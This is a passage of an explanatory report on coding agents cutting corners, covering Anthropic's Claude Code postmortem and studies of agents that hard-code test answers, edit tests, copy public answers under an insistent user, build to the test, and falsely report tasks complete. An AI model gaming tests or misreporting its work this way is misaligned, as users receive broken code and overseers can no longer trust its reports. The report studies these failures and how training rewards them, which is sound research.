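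Lifting the cut-off made little difference overall. Before the change, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly lower than the same model did working one item at a time, and afterwards 47 did. The repeats were new attempts rather than continuations, and each average covers only two runs, so some of the gains may be luck. Poor budgeting ruined several runs, but most of the weak results had other causes.

Overspending is not always the model's mistake. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets in public software projects. A loop that keeps retrying a failed request can cost thousands of dollars if the harness has no spending limit. The collection shows that overruns recur across many projects, but doesn't measure how common they are.

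In one run of Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misread the size of its task and stopped so early that it seemed to be taking an extreme shortcut. It had to classify about 2.6 million pairs of searches and products, but it submitted 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. The tool it used to open the file had shown only the first 49 lines, along with a notice that there were more. The model concluded that the file contained 49 items, so a larger budget would not have helped.

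## Claude Code's cost and latency savings in spring 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it skipped steps, stopped early and forgot what it was doing. OpenAI never explained the similar complaints about ChatGPT in 2023, but this time the company published causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated 23 April, attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the model:

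| Change | In effect | Purpose | What the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Some of its reasoning and checking |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Its reasons for earlier decisions |
| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final responses | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Space for written working |

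### Less reasoning by default

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then waited so long for the model to finish reasoning that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits, so on 4 March it made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" in the March release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*.

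The effort setting also controls how much the model reads and checks. If a programmer asks Claude to change how an online shop calculates discounts, at high effort it might first search for every file that uses the calculation. At medium effort, it might edit only the obvious file and report that it has finished, leaving the checkout page broken. The cause would be a setting that Anthropic chose, though the programmer would see it as carelessness.

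Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that a dialog had told users about the new default. Another user there hadn't noticed it until the quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. Some may have preferred it, but according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in the desktop app or in Cowork, a related Anthropic product.

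Anthropic says it reversed the decision on 7 April, but the reversal seems to have been incomplete. Its release notes list the change from medium to high default effort for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only in a later version, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. If the notes are accurate, those subscribers had the lower default for 49 days rather than 34, until two days after Anthropic says it had resolved everything.

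### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. After a long enough pause, Anthropic's servers discard their cached copy of this history and have to process all of it again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example of a session holding 900,000 tokens, in which a single message after an hour's break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

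On 26 March, Anthropic made a change to Claude Code that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the program instead deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost.

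The effect resembles forgetting more than rushing. Claude might work out that it must not change a certain function because another program depends on it. The history would keep the edits it made as a result but lose that conclusion, so an hour later Claude might rewrite the function. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, none of which saved the model work and some of which added to it.

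The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Each deletion altered the history, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process more text at full price. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, but the bug can't explain limits that drained quickly before 26 March. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) describes another user's analysis of 119,866 requests, which found that from about 6 March most cached text expired after five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic employee called the shorter expiry ongoing optimisation and argued that it was cheaper overall. It may have saved Anthropic money while using up subscribers' allowances faster.

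Anthropic fixed the deletion bug on 10 April and described it as a corner case, because it affected only sessions that had sat idle. How rare that case is depends on how often people return to idle sessions. The developer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and he estimates that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

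### A limit on words between tool calls

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model wrote at length, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

A model can use the text it writes between tool calls as working notes. If Claude writes that two tests failed for the same reason and that it still has to check a third, it reads those words before its next step. With only 25 words, it may record the conclusion and leave out the open question. The loss of these notes is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic has not tested it, and Claude could still have worked through the question in its hidden reasoning, which the limit did not cover.

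Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether it means 3 percentage points or 3% of the previous score. If a model normally passes 80% of 500 tasks and the instruction had no effect, a drop of at least 3 points would still appear by chance about 12% of the time. Across six such evaluations, the chance of seeing at least one such drop would be better than even. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared for both models. Reliably detecting a 3-point drop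 takes roughly 2,800 attempts with each prompt, or fewer if the tester compares results task by task, which helps explain why the earlier tests missed it.

An average also doesn't show what went wrong in the failed tasks, and it may understate the harm in long jobs. If a job needs twenty successful steps in a row and each becomes 3% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing the job falls by 46%. But the instruction was in effect for only four days, so it can't account for complaints made in March.

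### Why the causes were hard to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March, seven weeks before it published its findings. Each of the three changes affected different users on a different schedule. From 26 March to 7 April, for example, one user's session might have had less reasoning, another's might have had missing reasoning, and a third's might have had both. Together, their complaints looked like a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Because most users kept the medium default, few could report that high effort had fixed the problem.

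At first, neither staff use at Anthropic nor the standard evaluations reproduced the complaints. Many staff were using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, so their experience was not representative. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which an automated test would normally not include. Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

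The bug also got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and finding it took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

### What users' logs add

The postmortem is a company's account of its own mistakes, so independent records are valuable. The most detailed is a log analysis by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, filed it as a complaint to Anthropic. It covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls, and measures how often the model read files before changing them:

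| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

We would expect lower effort to reduce the number of reads per edit, but the decline began more than two weeks before Anthropic changed the default. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, and then to between 1.6 and 2.2 in March. The postmortem can therefore explain only the later, smaller part of the decline.

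The estimated length of the model's reasoning also fell early, from a median of about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. In March, the reasoning disappeared from the logs, which the analysis treats as concealment. Cherny replied that Anthropic had only stopped displaying it and that the model reasoned as much as before. But a display change doesn't explain a drop measured while all the reasoning was still visible. He also named two changes that would have affected the length of reasoning. The medium default came too late to explain the drop, but adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, became the default on 9 February.

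Adaptive thinking fits the timing, but the logs can't establish that it was the cause. The logs begin on 30 January, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the early figures may partly describe an older model. Those figures also come from only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last period. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project to ten or more across ten projects, and some of that work may have needed less reading.

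Other figures in the analysis, which Claude itself wrote up, are much less reliable. One is an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March. The February data contain 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests. Every prompt normally needs at least one request, so many February requests must be missing.

The analysis also reports that a script flagged Claude 173 times after 8 March, and never before, for trying to stop early, asking needless permission or blaming a fault on existing code. But the user wrote the script in response to such behaviour and doesn't mention running it on the older sessions, so the zero may mean little. The script also searches for phrases such as "existing bug", which are sometimes accurate because the bug predates Claude's changes.

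The best evidence about adaptive thinking comes from bcherny at Anthropic, who read five transcripts from another user. bcherny reported that every request had gone out at high effort, so the default effort setting wasn't to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for the payment service Stripe, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Five transcripts are a small sample, and the user still got poor results after switching adaptive thinking off. But the postmortem, published about two weeks later, doesn't mention adaptive thinking, even to rule it out.

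### The operator's economy and the model's disposition

The three changes in the postmortem were savings by the operator. Anthropic altered how much reasoning Claude Code requested, what history the model received and how much it was told to write. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, and InfoQ adds that the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stayed the same. The model behaved differently because its conditions had changed, not because it had acquired a new tendency to cut corners, as it might have if Anthropic had trained it with a length penalty. Anthropic could reverse the changes without retraining the model.

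The claim that the models were not to blame rests mostly on Anthropic's word, though Willison accepts it. A few people in the Hacker News discussion reported that Claude had also got worse in other companies' tools, which changes to Claude Code wouldn't explain. The figures in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) don't settle whether the models got worse. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but the article doesn't explain how the team combined these into one figure. The testing company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1, so the two models barely differed. A better test would run the same tasks through the API, with the same settings, before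 and after the complaints began.

It is clearer that Anthropic economised than why it did. The company says it wanted to reduce waiting times and preserve users' allowances, and it denies degrading its models to cope with demand. It also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Shorter reasoning reduces both waiting time and computing use, so the changes fit either motive. Laurenzo and benvanik's logs offer little support for the suspicion that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times. From 8 March, the estimated median length of reasoning was 589 characters during Pacific working hours and 485 outside them. If daytime demand were the cause, one would expect shorter reasoning during working hours.

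Adaptive thinking falls partly on each side of the distinction. Anthropic, as the operator, chose to let the model determine when to reason, and could reverse that choice with a setting. But the model's training led it to skip reasoning on a question about a Stripe version number.

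## Coding agents that write code for the tests alone

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety and testing report released with the model in February 2025, reports that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic reported this shortcut in Claude Code a year before the product's decline in spring 2026, and the shortcut came from the model's training rather than from the software around the model.

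Programmers test a function by running it on inputs for which they already know the right answer. Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that recognises leap years and supplies tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. This code passes all four:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    # special case for the tests
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

A leap-year function that recognizes only two listed years is wrong for every other leap year, including 2028. Writing such code is called special-casing, because the code returns the right result for the tested inputs but doesn't solve the general problem. Since every test passes, the programmer may not notice the error until the function fails in real use.

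### What Claude 3.7 Sonnet did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried to write a general solution first, then ran the tests and debugged its code, often several times. If tests still failed, it sometimes added special cases for them. Anthropic saw this mainly when the model couldn't find a complete solution, when the tests made conflicting demands, or when unusual inputs didn't fit the general method. Most often, this code returned the values the tests expected. In other cases, the model edited the tests to match what its code produced.

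The model often labelled a special case in a comment, such as "special case for test XYZ". Such comments make special-casing easier to discover than a skipped check. But programmers have to read the code to find them, and have little reason to when all the tests pass.

The model's reasoning may be a worse guide to special-casing than its comments. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions, Anthropic checked whether the model acknowledged in its chain of thought the clues that had changed its answer. When the clue resembled an opportunity for reward hacking, the model essentially never acknowledged it, scoring 0.00 on both sets of questions. The experiment didn't test coding, so it doesn't show that the model concealed its special-casing.

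Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, where a program that passes the tests by special-casing can score as well as a correct one. Human testers had missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after many failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic reduced but did not eliminate it before launch. The company advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

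### Lower rates in Claude 4

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave rates for both models and their predecessor:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems prone to hacking, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
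| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The newer models did better on every measure, but the problems in the first two rows favour them. Anthropic picked those problems because Sonnet 3.7 had already shown some tendency to game them, so a model with different weaknesses would probably have looked better on them anyway.

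The same two rows also show improvements of different sizes. The rate fell by about 80% for Opus 4 and 90% for Sonnet 4 according to the classifier, but by a little under half according to the hidden tests, which the models never saw. The gap may arise because hidden tests also fail honest solutions that overlook a case, which training against special-casing wouldn't necessarily prevent. The newer models' special-casing may also have been harder for the classifier to recognise.

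The impossible tasks looked like ordinary requests, but no honest solution could pass, for example because of a bug in a test. In one, the agent had to write a function that calculates integrals, but the fourth test expected 0.1526 instead of the correct answer, about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function, couldn't work out why the fourth test failed, and hard-coded the answers to all four tests. It told the user that the function was finished and listed the special cases as a feature that ensured "exact matching".

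Anthropic then repeated the request with an instruction to write a general solution, avoid hard-coding any test, and report any test that was wrong. Sonnet 3.7 still special-cased the broken test and called its solution "reasonably general". Opus 4 also special-cased the test after the plain request, but noted that the expected value seemed wrong. With the instruction, it left its correct function unchanged and reported the bug in the test.

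This instruction cut Sonnet 4's rate from 51% to 7% without giving it any new skill, so the model could often already recognise and report an impossible task, but didn't do so unless asked. Sonnet 3.7's rate barely changed, so it was either worse at recognising such tasks or worse at following the instruction.

Anthropic originally published rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4 on the tasks with the instruction, and corrected them after finding an error. The caption still contains the ninefold reduction for Opus 4 and the suggestion that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. On the corrected figures, the instruction reduced Opus 4's rate by a factor of 2.7 and Sonnet 4's by a factor of 7, so Sonnet 4 was easier to steer.

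### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) turned the idea of impossible tasks into a public benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, and used it to test eight models from several companies. (Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes three of the eight.) The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the leap-year example, the specification would still give the usual rule, but a test might require the code to treat 2023 as a leap year.

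The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Because at least one test contradicts the specification, any solution that passes every test violates these instructions. The pass rate is therefore the rate of violations, which is a less ambiguous measure than a classifier's rating of the code.

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected value. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests contradict each other as well as the specification. The benchmark includes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing real software projects, and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which are shorter and self-contained. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the known correct repair failed the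 altered tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. One likely reason for the gap between the SWE-bench versions is that a single odd value in a large project can look intentional, whereas two tests that require different results from the same code are plainly broken. Some of the 76% may therefore come from agents that misjudged which source to trust, though that explanation is less plausible for the 54%.

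The models used four methods: special-casing, editing the tests (which the prompt forbade), writing code that made comparisons succeed falsely, and writing code that gave different answers to the same question. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their violations. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally violated the instructions more often, although newer Claude models did so less often than Sonnet 3.7. Models also violated the instructions more often on tasks whose original versions were easier. This seems to contradict Anthropic's account that models special-case when they are struggling.

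The scoring may explain both results. An agent normally has to pass the tests that the researchers left intact as well as the impossible one. If it can't do the rest of the task, it fails even if it writes a special case for the impossible test, and the benchmark records no violation. A weak model on a hard task could therefore try to game the tests every time and still score close to zero. Because the benchmark counts only successful violations, it can't show whether difficulty makes a model more or less likely to attempt them.

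### Prompts, feedback and a way to stop

The wording of the prompt greatly affected results on LiveCodeBench. The loosest of four prompts asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict, so passing the tests is then a defensible choice. A second prompt dropped the demand to pass, but GPT-5 and o3 violated the specification more than 85% of the time with each of these two prompts.

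The strictest prompt instructed the model to stop and explain the problem if tests were flawed, and not to adapt its code to them. With this prompt, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 92% to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks did not differ significantly between prompts.

The strict wording helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The warning at the start had less effect there perhaps because a long task gives an agent more to keep track of than one function and its tests.

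When Zhong and colleagues let an agent submit repeatedly and told it which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Repeated submissions also raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so operators have a good reason to allow them.

The researchers suggest that models may be more likely to cheat after honest attempts have failed. This would fit Sonnet 3.7's pattern, but the rate could also rise because extra submissions give an agent more chances to make a violation work, even if failure had no effect on what it tried. The agents could also run commands and read the tests before submitting, so a single submission could follow many failed attempts.

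Giving agents a way to stop had a much larger effect on some models. In one version of the experiment, an agent that found an error in the task could end the run by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

The strict prompt already included an instruction to stop and explain. But in the main experiment, the harness required a fixed number of turns and returned more test results after each failed submission. An agent that correctly reported a flawed test would presumably just get another failed result. At least part of the 54% may therefore be due to the harness not accepting the right answer.

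Restricting access to the tests also helps. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, violations fell almost to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on those tasks. Read-only access was especially effective against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from special-casing the tests.

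Reviewing the transcripts afterwards was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, Opus 4.1 kept an outdated behaviour that the task asked it to replace, because the altered test required the old behaviour. It justified this as "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted the explanation. A human reviewer in a hurry might have done the same, since keeping old behaviour is often good practice.

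### Pressure from a user who watches the score

In ImpossibleBench, failing tests put the agent under pressure. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) adds a user who keeps asking for better results. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices or identifying dog breeds. The agent writes a program that learns from training examples and makes predictions for a public evaluation set. The agent can open the file that contains the correct answers for that set.

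After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for an improvement, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers also score the predictions on a private set that the agent never sees. If an agent copies the public answers, its public score rises but its private score does not. Copying answers is a different method from special-casing a unit test, but both produce programs that do well only on the cases used to judge them.

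Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task and found exploitation on every task and in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%). (The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but the rates it reports for each family of models fit 403 better.) OpenAI's GPT models exploited the answers in 61% of their runs and Claude models in 27%, while DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama models rarely did.

The two leading model families also exploited the answers differently. GPT models copied them into their predictions in 94% of their exploitative rounds, while Claude models used them as extra training data in 71% of theirs. Training on the answers is less harmful than copying them because more examples can improve a program, but the public score is then no longer a fair measure of the program's quality.

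To measure the effect of pressure, the researchers varied the user's tone on three tasks with four agents, running each combination once. That gives 12 runs for each tone:

| User's tone | Example | Runs exploiting by round 5 | Average first exploitative round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Demanding | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Insistent | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
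| Abusive | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

If tone made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the friendly and insistent users by round 5 would occur about 4% of the time. For such a small experiment, this is reasonable evidence that tone matters. The apparent recovery under abuse is much weaker evidence, because a gap of four runs in twelve could easily be due to chance.

The agents also did worse on the private data under pressure. Chen and colleagues ranked this performance from 0 to 1, and it fell from 0.92 with the friendly user to 0.33 with the insistent one. Someone who saw only the public score would have concluded that the complaints were improving the work.

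The main benchmark used the insistent tone, so the figure of 403 describes agents under fairly strong pressure. Unlike ImpossibleBench's results, it doesn't count broken instructions, because the standard prompt never told agents not to use the public answers. Most users would still object to a program that copies those answers, since it is useless on new data.

In this smaller experiment, all 12 runs with the standard prompt exploited the answers. With an added reminder to treat the answers as test data rather than training data, 9 of 12 still did. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or direct prediction reduced this to 1 of 12.

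The reminder failed on a task of locating characters in Japanese texts. Claude Opus 4.6 reread it and decided not to train on the public answers, but then copied them into its predictions. Its public score was perfect, but its private score was 0.01 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on another task under the explicit ban, at first proposed a similar shortcut, then reread the instruction and went back to ordinary work.

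### Fair tests and a missing library

Agents can write code for the tests alone even without a broken test or an impatient user. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz of Microsoft gave agents a task they could complete and tests that a correct solution would pass. The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The agents had to recreate an interactive table from Microsoft's Fluent UI in a different programming framework. The instructions asked for a library, a set of reusable parts that other programmers can build into their own applications. The researchers had 222 tests of what the table did in a browser, such as sorting rows and resizing columns. In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see which failed, but couldn't read the test code.

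Without the tests, the agents built genuine but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. Their own tests didn't try the table in a browser, as a user would. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided that its existing tests "cover the logic", and its library was missing 33 behaviours.

With the tests, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. But the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library, and in seven runs the agent had built some of the tested behaviour directly into the page rather than the library. A programmer who installed the library would not get that behaviour, or would get an untested version of it.

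Ma and colleagues examined four parts of each library (row selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation), or 48 parts across the twelve runs. In 12 cases, the library contained the part but the page used its own copy. In another 8, the library had no working version. To check that the page didn't use the 12 library parts, the researchers disabled them one at a time, and the test scores didn't change. When they disabled the resizing part in a library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

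The agents did not mention any of this in their final reports. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library in it, but reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and passed all 222 tests that it ran. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent set out to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and later declared the library complete.

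The Claude agent responded better to the prompt than the GPT-5.5 agent did. When the instructions described the tests as an aid rather than the goal, the Claude agent's demonstration page used the library in all three runs, compared with one of three under a looser prompt. The GPT-5.5 agent wrote code just to pass the tests in five of its six runs, regardless of the prompt. In the sixth, it never ran the tests, and its library scored 161, similar to the libraries from the runs without tests.

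Ma and colleagues don't consider this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and the agents didn't exploit a flaw in them. That distinction matters to test designers, who would find nothing to fix. But for the person who asked for a library, a page without one still defeats the purpose of the task, even if it gets a perfect score. The experiment covers only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is.

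### How much passing code falls short

A larger audit, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough upper bound. It examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The solutions came from recent versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each one, a GPT-5.5 agent looked for requirements in the task description that the code might violate and wrote new tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, and a second agent checked that the task required the behaviour being tested.

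Of the 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one new test. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch. If these failures count as unsolved tasks, the overall success rate falls from 50.6% to 33.2%.

This figure includes honest oversights, so it is far from a rate of special-casing. In one example, the agent's code for replacing selected items in a list worked unless someone used a list to replace its own items. Few programmers would have thought of that case. In another example, however, the tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than a certain size. The agent's code cut off the end of the file, which made it unusable, and included a comment about forcing the file to be smaller.

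Code can pass fixed tests without solving the task, either because the agent tailored it to the tests or because the agent overlooked something they don't check. On SWE-bench Verified, agents normally can't see the tests that decide their score, so they can't tailor code to them, and most of the failures there are probably oversights. Yao and colleagues also rely on language models to judge what a task requires. Running each new test on the reference solution filters out tests that require incorrect behavior, but not all tests that require behavior the description left open.

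### Whether writing for the tests saves effort

Special-casing has the same result as an effort-saving shortcut, since it leaves out requested work and presents the task as done. It is much less clear that a model does it to save effort. In the leap-year example, the correct rule also fits on one line. A special case saves work only when the general solution is hard to find, and Sonnet 3.7 usually resorted to one after it had already put work into several failed attempts.

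When a task is impossible, the response that takes the least work is a short message saying that the test is wrong. Opus 4 instead ran the failing integral test many times, tried various edits and finally wrote a special case. The special case may have saved further attempts, but a model trying to minimise its work should have stopped much earlier.

Times from Ma and colleagues also support this. Claude took about 17 to 27 minutes per run without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and it ran the tests between 35 and 114 times. These times are not conclusive for GPT-5.5, which built to the test more often. But 9 of the 12 library parts that existed but went unused were from GPT-5.5. In those cases, the agent wrote the same behaviour in both the library and the page, which is more work than doing the job properly.

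The eight library parts with no working version are real omissions. Claude also wrote no test files of its own in any run with the researchers' tests, but wrote 10 or 11 in each run without them. It seems to have shifted its effort towards whatever the tests measured rather than reduced its total effort. The agents without tests look more like they were saving effort, since they finished quickly and left out 33 to 74 behaviours. But no limit forced them to stop, and they may have believed they were done.

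Agents don't always work on a task for long before they exploit its tests. Before building their benchmark, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each write a program to predict people's incomes, in five separate runs. All ten runs reached a perfect public score by using the public answers, while accuracy on the private data stayed near 81%. Opus 4.6 first used the answers in round 3.6 on average, often after several ordinary attempts. GPT-5.4 first used them in round 1.4 on average, so at least three of its five runs did so in the first round, before the user had asked for any improvement.

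Copying the answers immediately avoids the work of building a better program, so saving effort could explain those runs. But copying also earned a perfect score, which a program without copied answers was very unlikely to reach, so a model trying only to score well would have made the same choice.

If cost pressure causes special-casing, agents should do it more often as tokens run short. If pressure to show success is the cause, special-casing should depend on how much emphasis the user or harness instructions place on passing, and on whether the agent can end the task acceptably without a pass. The effect of the user's tone supports the second explanation, because the insistent user asked for a higher score and never for a cheaper or faster solution.

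The option to flag a task for a human is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 was avoiding work or avoiding failure. Flagging gave it an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests, but also ended the run immediately, so an agent with either motive would have had equal reason to use it.

The experiments with broken tests, insistent users and the table library varied the prompts and the agents' access to tests, but not the amount of work an agent could do. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving agents the same broken test at several effort settings and counting the honest attempts before the first special case. They could also check whether agents use a flag to report a problem or to finish early, by having the flag send the agent on to another long task instead of ending its run.

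## How training can reward the shortcut

Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring attempts more likely, whatever led the model to make them. A shortcut that scores better can therefore become a habit, even if it takes as much work as doing the job properly. This can happen when tests are incomplete, for example. A model can also learn how much to write from a quirk in how some training code handles length, from short examples it is given to copy, and from human raters' preferences, though not all of these lead it to write less.

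### When a special case outscores an honest solution

Suppose a model in training faces a hard programming task. It passes the tests 40% of the time when it tries to write a general solution and 95% of the time when it special-cases the tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average rewards are 0.40 and 0.95, so training favours special-casing. This would be true even if the special case took twice as long to write, because the reward doesn't depend on length or time.

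Now suppose that a detector catches 30% of special cases. Cancelling the reward for those is not enough, because special-casing would still earn 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. If the developer instead subtracts a penalty P whenever the detector catches a special case, honest work comes out ahead only if

0.95 − 0.3 × P < 0.40

P must therefore be more than 0.55 / 0.3, or about 1.83, times the reward for passing. If the detector also flags 5% of honest solutions, P must be more than 2.2 times that reward.

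The penalty needed is larger on tasks where honest work seldom passes:

| Honest solutions that pass | Penalty needed if 30% are caught | Penalty needed if 60% are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| 40% | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The 0% row describes a task with a broken test. An agent that reports the fault and stops would normally score 0 on it, so training on even a few broken tasks could reward special-casing. The pattern in the table also fits the behavior of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mostly special-cased tests after its honest attempts had failed.

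Training can't reinforce a special case that the model never tries. Similarly, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if a model never produces a correct answer. But a single lucky attempt can have a large effect. The training procedure GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model makes sixteen attempts at a task and only the one with a special case passes, that attempt gets a value of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Liu and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In this example, the weight is about twice what it would be for a problem the model solves half the time.

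These pass rates are invented, so the calculation shows only that incomplete checking is enough to produce special-casing. The evidence that this happened in practice is Anthropic's own report that reward hacking during reinforcement learning caused the special-casing.

### Paying for the part that shows

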